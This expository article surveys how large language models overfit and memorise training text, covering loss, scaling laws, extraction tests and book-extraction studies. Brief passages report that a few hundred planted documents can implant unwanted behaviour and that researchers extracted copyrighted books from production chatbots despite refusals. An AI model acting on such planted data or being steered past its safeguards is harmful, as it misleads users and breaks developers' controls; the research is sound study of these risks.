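# Overfitting and memorisation in very large language models: when and why small training-data insertions are retained

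## Training, overfitting and memorisation in outline

A large language model is a computer program, built as a neural network, that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these by training the model, which means running it over a very large collection of text and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve its predictions. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar, widely known facts and the usual structure of a recipe or a contract. But a finished model may also reproduce a phone number that appeared on a single web page, and experimenters have implanted unwanted behaviour with as few as 250 documents added to the training data.

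Overfitting means that a model does better on its training data than on fresh data from the same source. Memorisation means that it retains information about a particular training example beyond what the rest of the data would have taught it. The two do not always occur together in very large language models, although people often treat them as the same thing. Small insertions, which are texts that somebody adds to the training data by accident or on purpose, are therefore worth studying separately.

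### Tokens, loss and updates

A language model works in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a document gives the probability of the whole document, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, set out:

$$\Pr(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

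A product of thousands of small numbers is awkward to handle, so practitioners take its logarithm, flip the sign and usually divide by the number of tokens. The result is the loss, and lower is better. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A loss of 2.5 nats per token means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 8 percent. Perplexity undoes the logarithm. Here it is $e^{2.5}\approx 12$, equivalent to choosing among twelve equally likely tokens. Dividing nats by 0.693 gives bits, so 2.5 nats is about 3.6 bits.

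Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step takes a batch of texts, computes the gradient (the direction in which each parameter would have to move to change the loss fastest) and moves the parameters a little way downhill. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, write the basic step as

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_\theta L(x_j,\theta_{\text{old}})$$

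where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $m$ for the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$, the learning rate, for the size of the step. Practical versions also rescale each parameter's step by its recent gradients, and most apply weight decay, a slight pull of every parameter towards zero.

Because of the sum in that formula, each update averages the effects of every text in the batch on the same parameters. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the batch size of Pythia, a family of open research models, as two million tokens. A 500-token document in such a batch contributes one part in four thousand of a single update. Training then continues on other text for perhaps a hundred thousand more updates, so it isn't obvious that the model should retain anything about the document. An exposure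 is one occasion on which training updates the model on a given text or a paraphrase of it, and an epoch is one full pass over the data.

Developers train a model in stages, and an insertion that enters during the first stage has to last through the later ones to remain in the finished model. The first and longest stage is pretraining, which applies the step above to a very large text collection. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete sequence from the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then another 50 or 100 billion that extend the model to long documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Supervised fine-tuning still minimises next-token loss, but on example conversations. In the recipe of *From Training Exposure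 to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the earlier OLMo 2, only the assistant's tokens count towards that loss. Preference training raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and the updates make rewarded answers more likely, for instance those that pass an automatic check.

### Overfitting, and what an average hides

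Developers detect overfitting by holding some text back from training and comparing the model's loss on it with the loss on the training data. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) split the loss on held-out text into the unpredictability of language itself, the model's failure to fit even its training data, and the gap between training loss and held-out loss, which is the overfitting. They note that this gap tends to be extremely small compared with the other two parts in language models that pass over their data only once or a few times.

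Some researchers instead use "overfitting" to mean the point at which held-out loss begins to rise. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) uses the word this way. *The Secret Sharer* calls this overtraining, which is a better name, and gives the example of a large language model trained on a small dataset, whose held-out loss began to rise at epoch 16. A gap between training and held-out loss can open long before held-out loss rises, while both are still falling.

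The gap between training and test loss is small because, in a single pass, each batch is new to the model when it arrives, so the loss on it is a fair test. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (2024) states formally that the current example is independent of the current parameters, which makes the training loss in effect the test loss. This independence fails in a second epoch. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) had already reported that one-epoch training does not overfit. Practice has followed, and *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that dropout, a standard guard against overfitting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes one-pass models worse.

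But the argument concerns the loss on a text before the model has trained on it. A training curve made of such measurements could not reveal memorisation however much the model retained afterwards. To look for it, one has to take the finished model back to its old documents. And even then the average may show nothing. Suppose that a million equally long training documents include 100 that the model has fitted almost perfectly, while the rest look like fresh text:

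- Training loss: (999,900 × 2.50 + 100 × 0.05) / 1,000,000 = 2.4998 nats per token
- Held-out loss: 2.5000 nats per token

The gap is about 0.01 percent, too small for the model to count as overfitted. The model still assigns a probability of about 8 percent to a 50-token passage from one of the hundred documents, compared with roughly $10^{-54}$ for an ordinary passage of that length.

Real models behave somewhat like this. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for about 12 epochs on 40 gigabytes of web text, and its training loss was only about 10 percent below its test loss. Carlini and colleagues still recovered hundreds of verbatim training sequences from it, including contact details that occurred in just one document. Over 12 epochs, the model was trained on those details at least 12 times. In the 2018 study, Carlini and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes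 of financial news and trained a network of about 600,000 parameters, stopping at the lowest held-out loss. The network was far too small to have stored the news text word for word, but it completed the number when given the first few digits.

Evidence closer to the one-pass case comes from Pythia, where Eichin and colleagues sampled 32 sequences that occur at most five times in the training data and that the finished one-billion-parameter model can recite. The model's loss on these sequences diverged from its loss on comparable ones within the first 1 percent of training. Part of this early gap probably doesn't reflect retention. If rare sequences are spread evenly through training, most of them had not yet occurred by then, so these texts may have been easier to predict. The loss on a text doesn't show whether the text was retained or merely predictable, so separating the two requires a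 proper definition of memorisation.

The typical training document seems to leave no detectable trace in the model. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) fitted a law to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and extrapolated it to current ratios of data to parameters. The law predicts that a test based on loss will distinguish the average training text from unseen text no better than chance. Because this prediction concerns the average text, it doesn't settle whether unusual documents can be detected.

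### Are there more parameters than data?

A popular explanation of memorisation holds that these models have more parameters than data and can therefore store whatever they like. Counted in tokens, this is wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced, trained over 400 models to find the best use of a fixed amount of computing. Its answer was to scale parameters and training tokens equally. With $P$ parameters and $N$ training tokens, the fitted law is

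$$L(P,N)=E+\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{N^{\beta}}$$

in which $E$ is the floor that the unpredictability of language imposes, the second term is the cost of too small a model and the third the cost of too little data. Computing grows roughly as $6PN$, and minimising the loss for a given budget leads to about 20 tokens per parameter. A 13-billion-parameter model at that ratio reads 260 billion tokens.

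Large language models used to be closer to the popular picture of having more parameters than training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports only one or two training tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and Gopher, flagship models from before Chinchilla. The ratio has since risen far above Chinchilla's 20, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B had roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. The picture is still partly right if we count documents instead of tokens, since Finzi and colleagues observe that modern models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. For a 4,000-token document, that means 200 parameters at the Chinchilla ratio, but only about two at Llama's. Models therefore do not retain rare texts by having an abundance of spare parameters for every text.

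### Random labels, double descent and benign overfitting

The idea that big networks can memorise all their training data comes largely from image recognition. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels in a standard image collection with random ones, so that the images no longer predicted the labels, and trained ordinary networks without changing any settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images was 90 percent, the same as guessing among ten classes. The same kinds of network do well when trained on real labels, so their success cannot come from being too simple to memorise, a point that *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates.

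In double descent, test error first follows the U-shaped curve described in textbooks, falling as a model grows and rising as it begins to fit noise. It then falls again once the model is well past the size at which it can fit the training set exactly. In benign overfitting, a model fits its training set perfectly, including the noise, and still predicts new data well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows that neither phenomenon is unique to neural networks. When many parameter settings fit the data equally well, a preference for simpler ones is enough to explain both phenomena, and even linear models can show double descent.

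The first finding, that gradient training can fit arbitrary content, is mainly what carries over to language models. But training doesn't necessarily do so whenever a model has the capacity. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small Transformers (the network design behind current language models) on division in modular arithmetic. Some had more than enough capacity to memorise the training examples but learned the general rule straight away instead. Song and Ye's explanation is that a model memorises first only if memorising is faster than learning the rule, and that memorising gets faster as models grow.

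Double descent matters less. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that it generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because ordinary regularisation, such as weight decay or early stopping, removes it. Morris and colleagues did produce it in language models, around the point where a small dataset outgrew the model's capacity. A pretraining run on hundreds of billions of tokens is far beyond that point. Its training loss stays around 2 nats per token, so the model never fits its data perfectly and benign overfitting in the strict sense does not arise. At most, a local version occurs, in which the model fits a few texts closely and the rest loosely.

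### Repeated passes over scarce data

The single pass is itself an approximation. The Olmo 3 developers feed in their best web text up to seven times, and good text is getting scarce enough that others will repeat more. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models for up to 16 epochs and found that one extra term in the Chinchilla law describes the damage well:

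$$L=E+\frac{A}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{N^{\beta}}+c\,R\,\frac{P}{U}$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, $N=U(1+R)$, and $c$ is a fitted constant. Repeated tokens continue to help through the third term but do harm through the fourth, and the harm is greater for a larger model trained on the same text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. With the corpus fixed, held-out loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and after about 4 for one with 2 billion. When unique data grew in step with model size, the best number of epochs barely changed, so the claim that larger models overfit faster applies to a fixed corpus.

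Overfitting also depends on the training settings. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and found that a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they raised weight decay to about 30 times its usual strength, the larger model did better again.

These models are small by current standards, and the results measure held-out loss, not whether any single text was retained. However, Chai and Xiong found that, with every count the same, replaying blocks of data back to back instead of spreading the repeats out raised held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Concentrating the repeats on fewer texts also raised it. If arrangement matters that much for average loss, the number of exposures alone is unlikely to determine whether one document is retained. The question is then what determines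 whether a text that occurs $k$ times among the $N$ training tokens of a model with $P$ parameters leaves a lasting trace.

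## What counts as memorising a training document

A model has memorised a text if its parameters contain that text. Nobody can read the parameters directly, so researchers mostly examine the model's outputs. They use the term extraction when a model outputs text from its training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes extraction from memorisation. A model can reproduce a text from memory only if it has memorised it, but it may also have memorised text that it never outputs. Cooper has led much of the recent work on extraction, a good part of which deals with how to draw sound conclusions about the parameters from outputs.

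### Tests that ask for the text

The simplest test gives the model the first $k$ tokens of a training text and lets it continue by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The text is extractable if the next $k$ tokens match the original exactly:

$$g_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_k)=(x_{k+1},\dots,x_{2k})$$

where $g_\theta$ is the model's greedy continuation. Studies of the Pythia models usually set $k=32$, as Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) do in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*. Elsewhere the usual choice is 50 tokens of prompt and 50 of target. Fifty tokens are about 37 English words, which Cooper describes as the accepted minimum for ruling out coincidence. Some authors, including *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), call this "discoverable" memorisation, because the tester already has the text, and keep "extractable" for what an outsider could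 recover without it.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, and the no can mislead. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 1 13B, an open model from Meta. The greedy continuation differs slightly from the book, so the model fails the test. But when it samples its tokens at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots normally do, it produces the exact passage about one time in seven. Probabilistic extraction measures this chance. With a prompt of $a$ tokens and a target of $T$ tokens,

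$$p=\prod_{t=a+1}^{a+T}\Pr(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The probabilities depend on the sampling rule, which in these studies allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. A single run of the model over the text gives every token's probability, so there is no need to draw samples. The usual threshold for success, $p\ge 0.1$ percent, is stricter than it sounds, because over 50 tokens it requires an average probability of about 87 percent per token.

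Near-verbatim extraction also counts continuations with a few small differences. It adds up the probability of every continuation $v$ that lies within $\varepsilon$ edits of the target $y$:

$$p_\varepsilon=\sum_{v:\,d(v,y)\le\varepsilon}\Pr(v\mid x_1,\dots,x_a)$$

Here $d$ is the number of tokens one would have to substitute, insert or delete. For the *Gatsby* passage, just three such variants have a combined probability of 36 percent. Computing the full sum is infeasible because more than a trillion continuations lie within two substitutions of a 50-token target. Cooper and colleagues instead search for the most probable ones, which gives a lower bound on the sum. On Wikipedia text, allowing for small differences raised the share of passages extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42 to 2.57 percent.

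### Tests that compare

None of these tests checks whether the model could have produced the text without having trained on it. Counterfactual memorisation does. One trains many models on different subsets $D$ of the data and compares those that saw the text with those that didn't:

$$\text{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{D\ni x}\big[s(\theta_D,x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D\not\ni x}\big[s(\theta_D,x)\big]$$

where $\theta_D$ is the model trained on $D$ and $s$ is some score, such as the probability of the text. This comes closest to the basic definition of memorisation, but it is also by far the most expensive test, and out of the question for a large model that a developer trains once.

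A cheaper approach keeps the model and changes the text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, collect texts of the same kind that appeared after the model's training data ended. The model cannot have memorised these, so their scores show how far predictability alone will go. With $N$ such control texts $w_i$, a training text $x$ gets the value

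$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(w_i)\ge s(x)\}}{N+1}$$

and counts as memorised only if this is small, meaning that almost no unseen text scores as high. They tried it on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the cut-off and 5,000 from after it. With a target of only 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.54 percent of the training passages, against a rate of 1.84 percent for unseen ones. So about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent, and the one unseen passage behind the second figure turned out to contain older text.

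Other definitions rest on compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits one needs to store the text with the model's help: a text of probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Morris and colleagues use this to define unintended memorisation. They compare the trained model $\hat\theta$ with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language:

$$\text{mem}_U(x)=-\log_2 p_{\text{ref}}(x)+\log_2\max\{p_{\hat\theta}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}$$

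This measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the text to the reference's, or zero if the trained model predicts the text no better than the reference does. A model holds about 177 bits of information about a 50-token passage if it has fitted the passage as closely as in the earlier example, with a loss of 0.05 nats per token against the reference's 2.5. The figure depends heavily on the reference. For real text, Morris and colleagues used a larger model trained on much more data, including everything the smaller model had seen, so anything the reference has memorised counts as general knowledge.

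Another compression test counts a text as memorised if someone can find a shorter prompt that makes the model output it. Without a control, this test can wrongly count text the model never saw. With Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt for a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky remark, but finding a shorter prompt doesn't show that it did.

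### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Even when a model does reproduce a text exactly, it may have done so for quite different reasons. Prashanth and colleagues sort the 64-token sequences that Pythia models complete into three groups:

- **Recitation:** the sequence has more than five copies in the training data. Software licences, Bible verses and web-page boilerplate are typical.
- **Reconstruction:** the sequence follows from a pattern, either a short phrase that repeats or numbers that count upwards.
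- **Recollection:** the sequence has at most five copies and no such pattern.

The cut-off has some basis in the data. Among texts with few copies, those that a model has memorised have noticeably lower perplexity than the others. This difference is largest at six copies and nearly disappears for heavily duplicated texts.

Recollection is the group that matters for small insertions. It made up 4.49 percent of what the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) reproduced and 11.34 percent of what the largest (12 billion) did. Most of the rest was recitation. The 11 percent figure probably overestimates what the model kept after a handful of exposures. Much of the recollected prose is legal or religious text, which often recurs in slightly different wording, and the count of duplicates includes only exact copies. Much of the recollected code follows templates that the two pattern rules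 miss. But when Prashanth and colleagues checked whether near-copies explain recollection, they found that rare sequences with more near-copies were no more likely to be memorised, or even less likely. They guess that the model learns the small differences between versions.

### Four hard cases

A long, unusual passage that a model recites word for word counts as memorised under all the definitions, but the definitions differ on other material. The classifications below mostly follow from the definitions.

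| Text | Exact continuation | Counterfactual | Unintended memorisation | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous quotation | Yes | No for one document, yes for all copies | Near zero if the reference knows it | Recitation |
| Counting sequence | Yes | No | Near zero | Reconstruction |
| Email address seen once | Usually no | Yes, if any trace remains | Some bits | Recollection, if reproduced |
| Fact recalled in paraphrase | No | Depends on the score | Few bits | None |

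When a model reproduces a famous quotation, it is hard to tell which document it memorised. Removing one web page that quotes the King James Bible would change nothing, since thousands of other copies would remain. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found an example in Phi 4, a model whose developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books. They tested it on a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates and could extract text in four small places. All four were well-known quotations that the model had memorised from other sources, including a Bible passage and a line from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech.

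A counting sequence shows the opposite problem. A model that has learned to count will pass any exact-continuation test on "41, 42, 43", even if that sequence was never in its training data. Every method that compares the model with a reference model, or with one that never saw the sequence, gives the right answer because the other model does just as well. Morris and colleagues make the same point with a training example that gives the value of $2^{100}$. A model may produce all 31 digits from memory or by doing the arithmetic, and the output is the same.

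Exact tests miss the most with the email address. Suppose a model trained without the page would give the address a probability of one in a trillion, and the trained model gives it one in ten thousand. Greedy decoding will almost certainly produce something else, and the probability is only a tenth of the usual threshold. Yet training on the page has raised it by a factor of a hundred million, or about 27 bits. A 32-token target makes the test even harder to pass, because the address is only part of the target and a model that gets the address right still fails if it gets one neighbouring word wrong.

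Tests that look for the original wording, including near-verbatim tests, miss a fact that the model retains only in paraphrase. Suppose a document mentions that a certain bridge opened in 1931. A model may answer questions about the bridge correctly without ever reproducing the sentence. Unintended memorisation captures a little of this learning, because the year has become easier to predict. Counterfactual memorisation can capture all of it, provided that $s$ scores the answers to questions rather than the probability of the sentence. People who plant text on purpose usually want to change what a model believes or does, not to have it recite their documents, so a failed extraction is weak evidence that their insertion had no effect.

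### How much recent models reproduce

The extraction studies of 2021 to 2023 mostly reported averages over random training sequences, and these were low, as they still are for most models. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) ran the 32-token test on 20 open models with known training data. StarCoder, trained only on code, completed nearly 10 percent of its sequences, and the rates of other families were up to a hundred times lower. Within a family, the rate rose steadily with model size. Code and other strictly structured text made up about three quarters of what the Pythia models had memorised. Ordinary prose made up 5.5 percent at one billion parameters and 8.6 percent at 12 billion.

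An average memorisation rate can hide large differences between books. In the 2025 study of books, Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, giving the model a 50-token prompt and asking for the next 50 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 percent of random sequences from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, but almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table gives the percentage of each of two books that lies within at least one passage the model would reproduce with the stated probability. All three models in the table trained on Books3, which contains both books.

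| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
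| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly exact copy of the entire book. Most of the 200 books were more like Richard Kadrey's fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, with less than 2 percent extractable even at the lenient threshold of 0.1 percent. Models of similar size also differed widely on the same book. At that threshold, about 49 percent of *The Alchemist* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B, but only 6 percent from Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 percent from DeepSeek V1 67B.

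Commercial chatbots are harder to test because they don't just continue a text and their developers train them to refuse requests to reproduce training text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four systems from 2025 in *Extracting books from production language models*, counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In the best run for each system, they recovered 95.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. Most of their runs on other books yielded 10 percent or less. Because the settings differed, we can't use these figures to rank the systems by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, and its refusal isn't evidence about what its parameters contain.

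These books are a poor guide to small insertions. Many copies and excerpts of *Harry Potter* exist across the web, so a model will have been trained on much of it many times. The results do show that a model can memorise a text of tens of thousands of words almost perfectly, and that a book can be in the training data without being memorised.

### Lower bounds, and verdicts that change with the measure

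A failed extraction test shows only that the text could not be extracted with that kind of prompt, decoding method and score. A different prompt may succeed. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80 percent with 800-token prompts.

The matched comparison also detects memorised text that the model is very unlikely to generate. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues used a later Dan Brown book as the control and measured how probable its passages were to Llama 3.1 70B. The highest probability, excluding quotations from older works, became the threshold for the earlier novel. By this standard the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, although only 12.3 percent would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Across the books they tested, the threshold lay between $10^{-27}$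 and $10^{-21}$. At the upper figure, one would need about $3\times10^{21}$ attempts to see the passage. A single control book is a weak basis for a threshold, but 55.6 percent of the novel still counted as memorised when they raised the threshold by a factor of 100,000.

So a test gives a lower bound on memorisation only if it excludes text the model could have guessed or copied from the prompt. The 10-token Wikipedia test did not exclude such text, and would have overstated the result without its control. The same issue underlies a current dispute over copyright. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reported that commercial models reproduced up to 85–90 percent of some copyrighted books after further fine-tuning. They counted every word within a match of five or more words, pooling 100 outputs for each excerpt. Cooper objects that five-word matches are often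 coincidental, and that the prompts summarised each passage closely enough to reveal much of its wording. Even after fine-tuning on artificial stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4 percent on *The Handmaid's Tale*, a result that Liu and colleagues treat as minimal extraction.

Liu and colleagues have since broken the matches down by length, which they had not done in the version Cooper criticised, and the results partly support the objection. When they fine-tuned on one author and tested on others, the models covered 48.5 percent of a book on average, but only 5.6 percent of the covered words lay in matches longer than 50 words. That is under 3 percent of a typical book. Some individual results still hold up. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9 percent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in such long matches, which neither chance nor a summary can explain. Liu and colleagues also compared each book with outputs meant for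 unrelated books and found an average score of 11.1 percent. This helps answer the charge of coincidence but not the charge about the prompts, because a summary of one novel reveals nothing about the wording of another. To answer the second charge, they would have to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training.

Which of two models memorises more can also depend on the measure. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained two three-billion-parameter models on the same text, including book excerpts repeated between 1 and 128 times. One model learned from left to right, while the other was also trained to fill in missing middles. The left-to-right model reproduced more passages exactly (3,279 against 2,230), but the fill-in-the-middle model scored slightly higher on a looser measure of overlap with the original.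 The fill-in-the-middle model also did better on exact reproduction for the most repeated excerpts, though it needed more repetitions to overtake the left-to-right model when the target was longer.

The choice between an exact test and a graded one matters even more when a text appears only a few times in the training data. Researchers trained the Hubble models on data with planted texts to study memorisation. In these models, loss shows an effect of the planted text at fewer copies than verbatim tests do.

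## Why fitting rare examples can be necessary

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that on some kinds of data a learner has to fit examples that appear only once to come close to the best possible accuracy, even though it will probably never see those exact examples again. The argument is about classification, where the learner gives each input a label, such as "bird" for a photograph, so it needs some adapting before it applies to language models.

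### Four premises and a bound

1. The data is a mixture of many subpopulations, which are groups of similar inputs that share a label. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide into species, viewpoints and backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common, but a long tail of rare ones makes up a substantial part of the data.
2. The learner cannot predict well on a subpopulation until it has at least one example from it.
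3. In a sample of $n$ examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Their examples are called singletons.
4. The learner does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is, and a single example doesn't reveal it.

If a singleton's subpopulation has a frequency near $1/n$, it has a fair chance of turning up again, and remembering the label will help. If the subpopulation is thousands of times rarer, remembering the label is useless. The learner cannot tell these cases apart, so it gets the benefit of the useful singletons only by fitting the useless ones as well. Feldman's bound puts a price on not doing so:

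$$\overline{\text{err}}(\pi,\mathcal F,A)\;\ge\;\text{opt}(\pi,\mathcal F)+\tau_1\cdot\mathbb E\big[\text{errn}_S(A,1)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the learning algorithm, $S$ is its training sample, and $\overline{\text{err}}$ is its expected error on new data. The list $\pi$ holds the possible frequencies of subpopulations, and $\mathcal F$ describes which labelings are likely before any data arrives. The term $\text{opt}$ is the lowest expected error that any algorithm could reach, and $\text{errn}_S(A,1)$ is the number of singletons that the trained model still gets wrong. The price of each one is

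$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

where $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that did appear once. It is also the chance that the next input comes from a given one of them.

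One of Feldman's examples can be illustrated with a training set of 10,000 examples and two possible labels. Half of the data comes from 5,000 moderately rare subpopulations, and the other half from 50 million extremely rare ones.

| | Moderately rare | Extremely rare |
|---|---|---|
| Subpopulations | 5,000 | 50,000,000 |
| Frequency of each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 |
| Expected number appearing exactly once | 1,840 | 5,000 |
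| Share of new inputs that come from these | 18.4% | 0.005% |

The sample contains about 6,840 singletons, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.27/n$. A learner that guesses on all of them gets half wrong, which lowers its accuracy by 3,420 × 0.27 / 10,000, or about 9.2 percentage points. Even the best learner errs on 34.2 percent of new inputs, because it has to guess whenever a subpopulation is new to it. Ignoring the singletons raises this to 43.4 percent. Nearly all of the added error comes from the 1,840 moderately rare singletons, and a learner that could identify the other 5,000 could ignore them with almost no loss of accuracy.

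A smoother distribution gives a similar result. Under Zipf's law, the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and ten labels, about 17 percent of the examples are singletons. Guessing on them adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error of about 15 percent.

The argument holds only if a good part of the data lies in subpopulations with frequencies near $1/n$, so having many singletons is not enough. Suppose we replace the 5,000 moderately rare subpopulations with 50 common ones that each make up 1 percent of the data. Half of the sample still consists of singletons, but ignoring them all lowers accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

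Even if some labels are wrong, fitting a singleton is still the best policy as long as its observed label is more likely to be correct than any other. Not fitting it increases expected error in proportion to how much more likely that label is than the next most likely one. In a well-covered subpopulation, the learner doesn't need to fit a wrong label, because it can infer the right one from the other examples.

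### The test on image models

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for memorised training images that each improve a model's accuracy on a few similar test images, as the theory predicts. They used the counterfactual memorisation score, with $s$ indicating whether the model gets the label right. Because leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs, they instead trained 2,000 models on random 70 percent subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. They used the same models to estimate the influence of each training image on each test image.

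About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those depended this strongly on just one training image.

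Removing the training images in such pairs from CIFAR-100 (at most 1,015 of 50,000) lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the test images in the pairs fell from 72.14 to 45.38 percent, which accounts for nearly the whole loss. The strongest pairs are less interesting because they were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which ended up in the data by accident when people assembled the datasets. But over 80 percent of the pairs had weaker influence, and most of those showed similar-looking objects in separate photographs.

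A recent objection is that Feldman and Zhang's score partly measures how well the other images generalise, since an image scores high only if models trained without it misclassify it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) instead measures memorisation by how accurately a network predicts randomly assigned labels. This measure did not correlate with Feldman and Zhang's scores on CIFAR-100, which the paper takes as evidence that less memorisation and better generalisation are not directly coupled. The result is a good reason to be careful with the word "memorisation", but it leaves Feldman's argument mostly intact. His bound is about labels that the rest of the data does not predict, and learning a random label does not help a model classify similar images.

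### Storing detail that is irrelevant

Retaining a document requires storing much more information than fitting a label. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which an accurate learner has to store nearly everything about its singletons. One task is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own reference string of $d$ random bits. A training example is the beginning of such a string, cut off at a random point, with some of its bits flipped. At test time, the learner sees another noisy beginning of the same string and has to predict the next bit.

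A learner with only one example of a string doesn't know where the test will stop, so it has to keep every bit. It also can't tell which bits are errors, so it keeps those too. Brown and colleagues measure the result as

$$I(X;M\mid P)=H(X\mid P)-H(X\mid M,P)=\Omega(nd)$$

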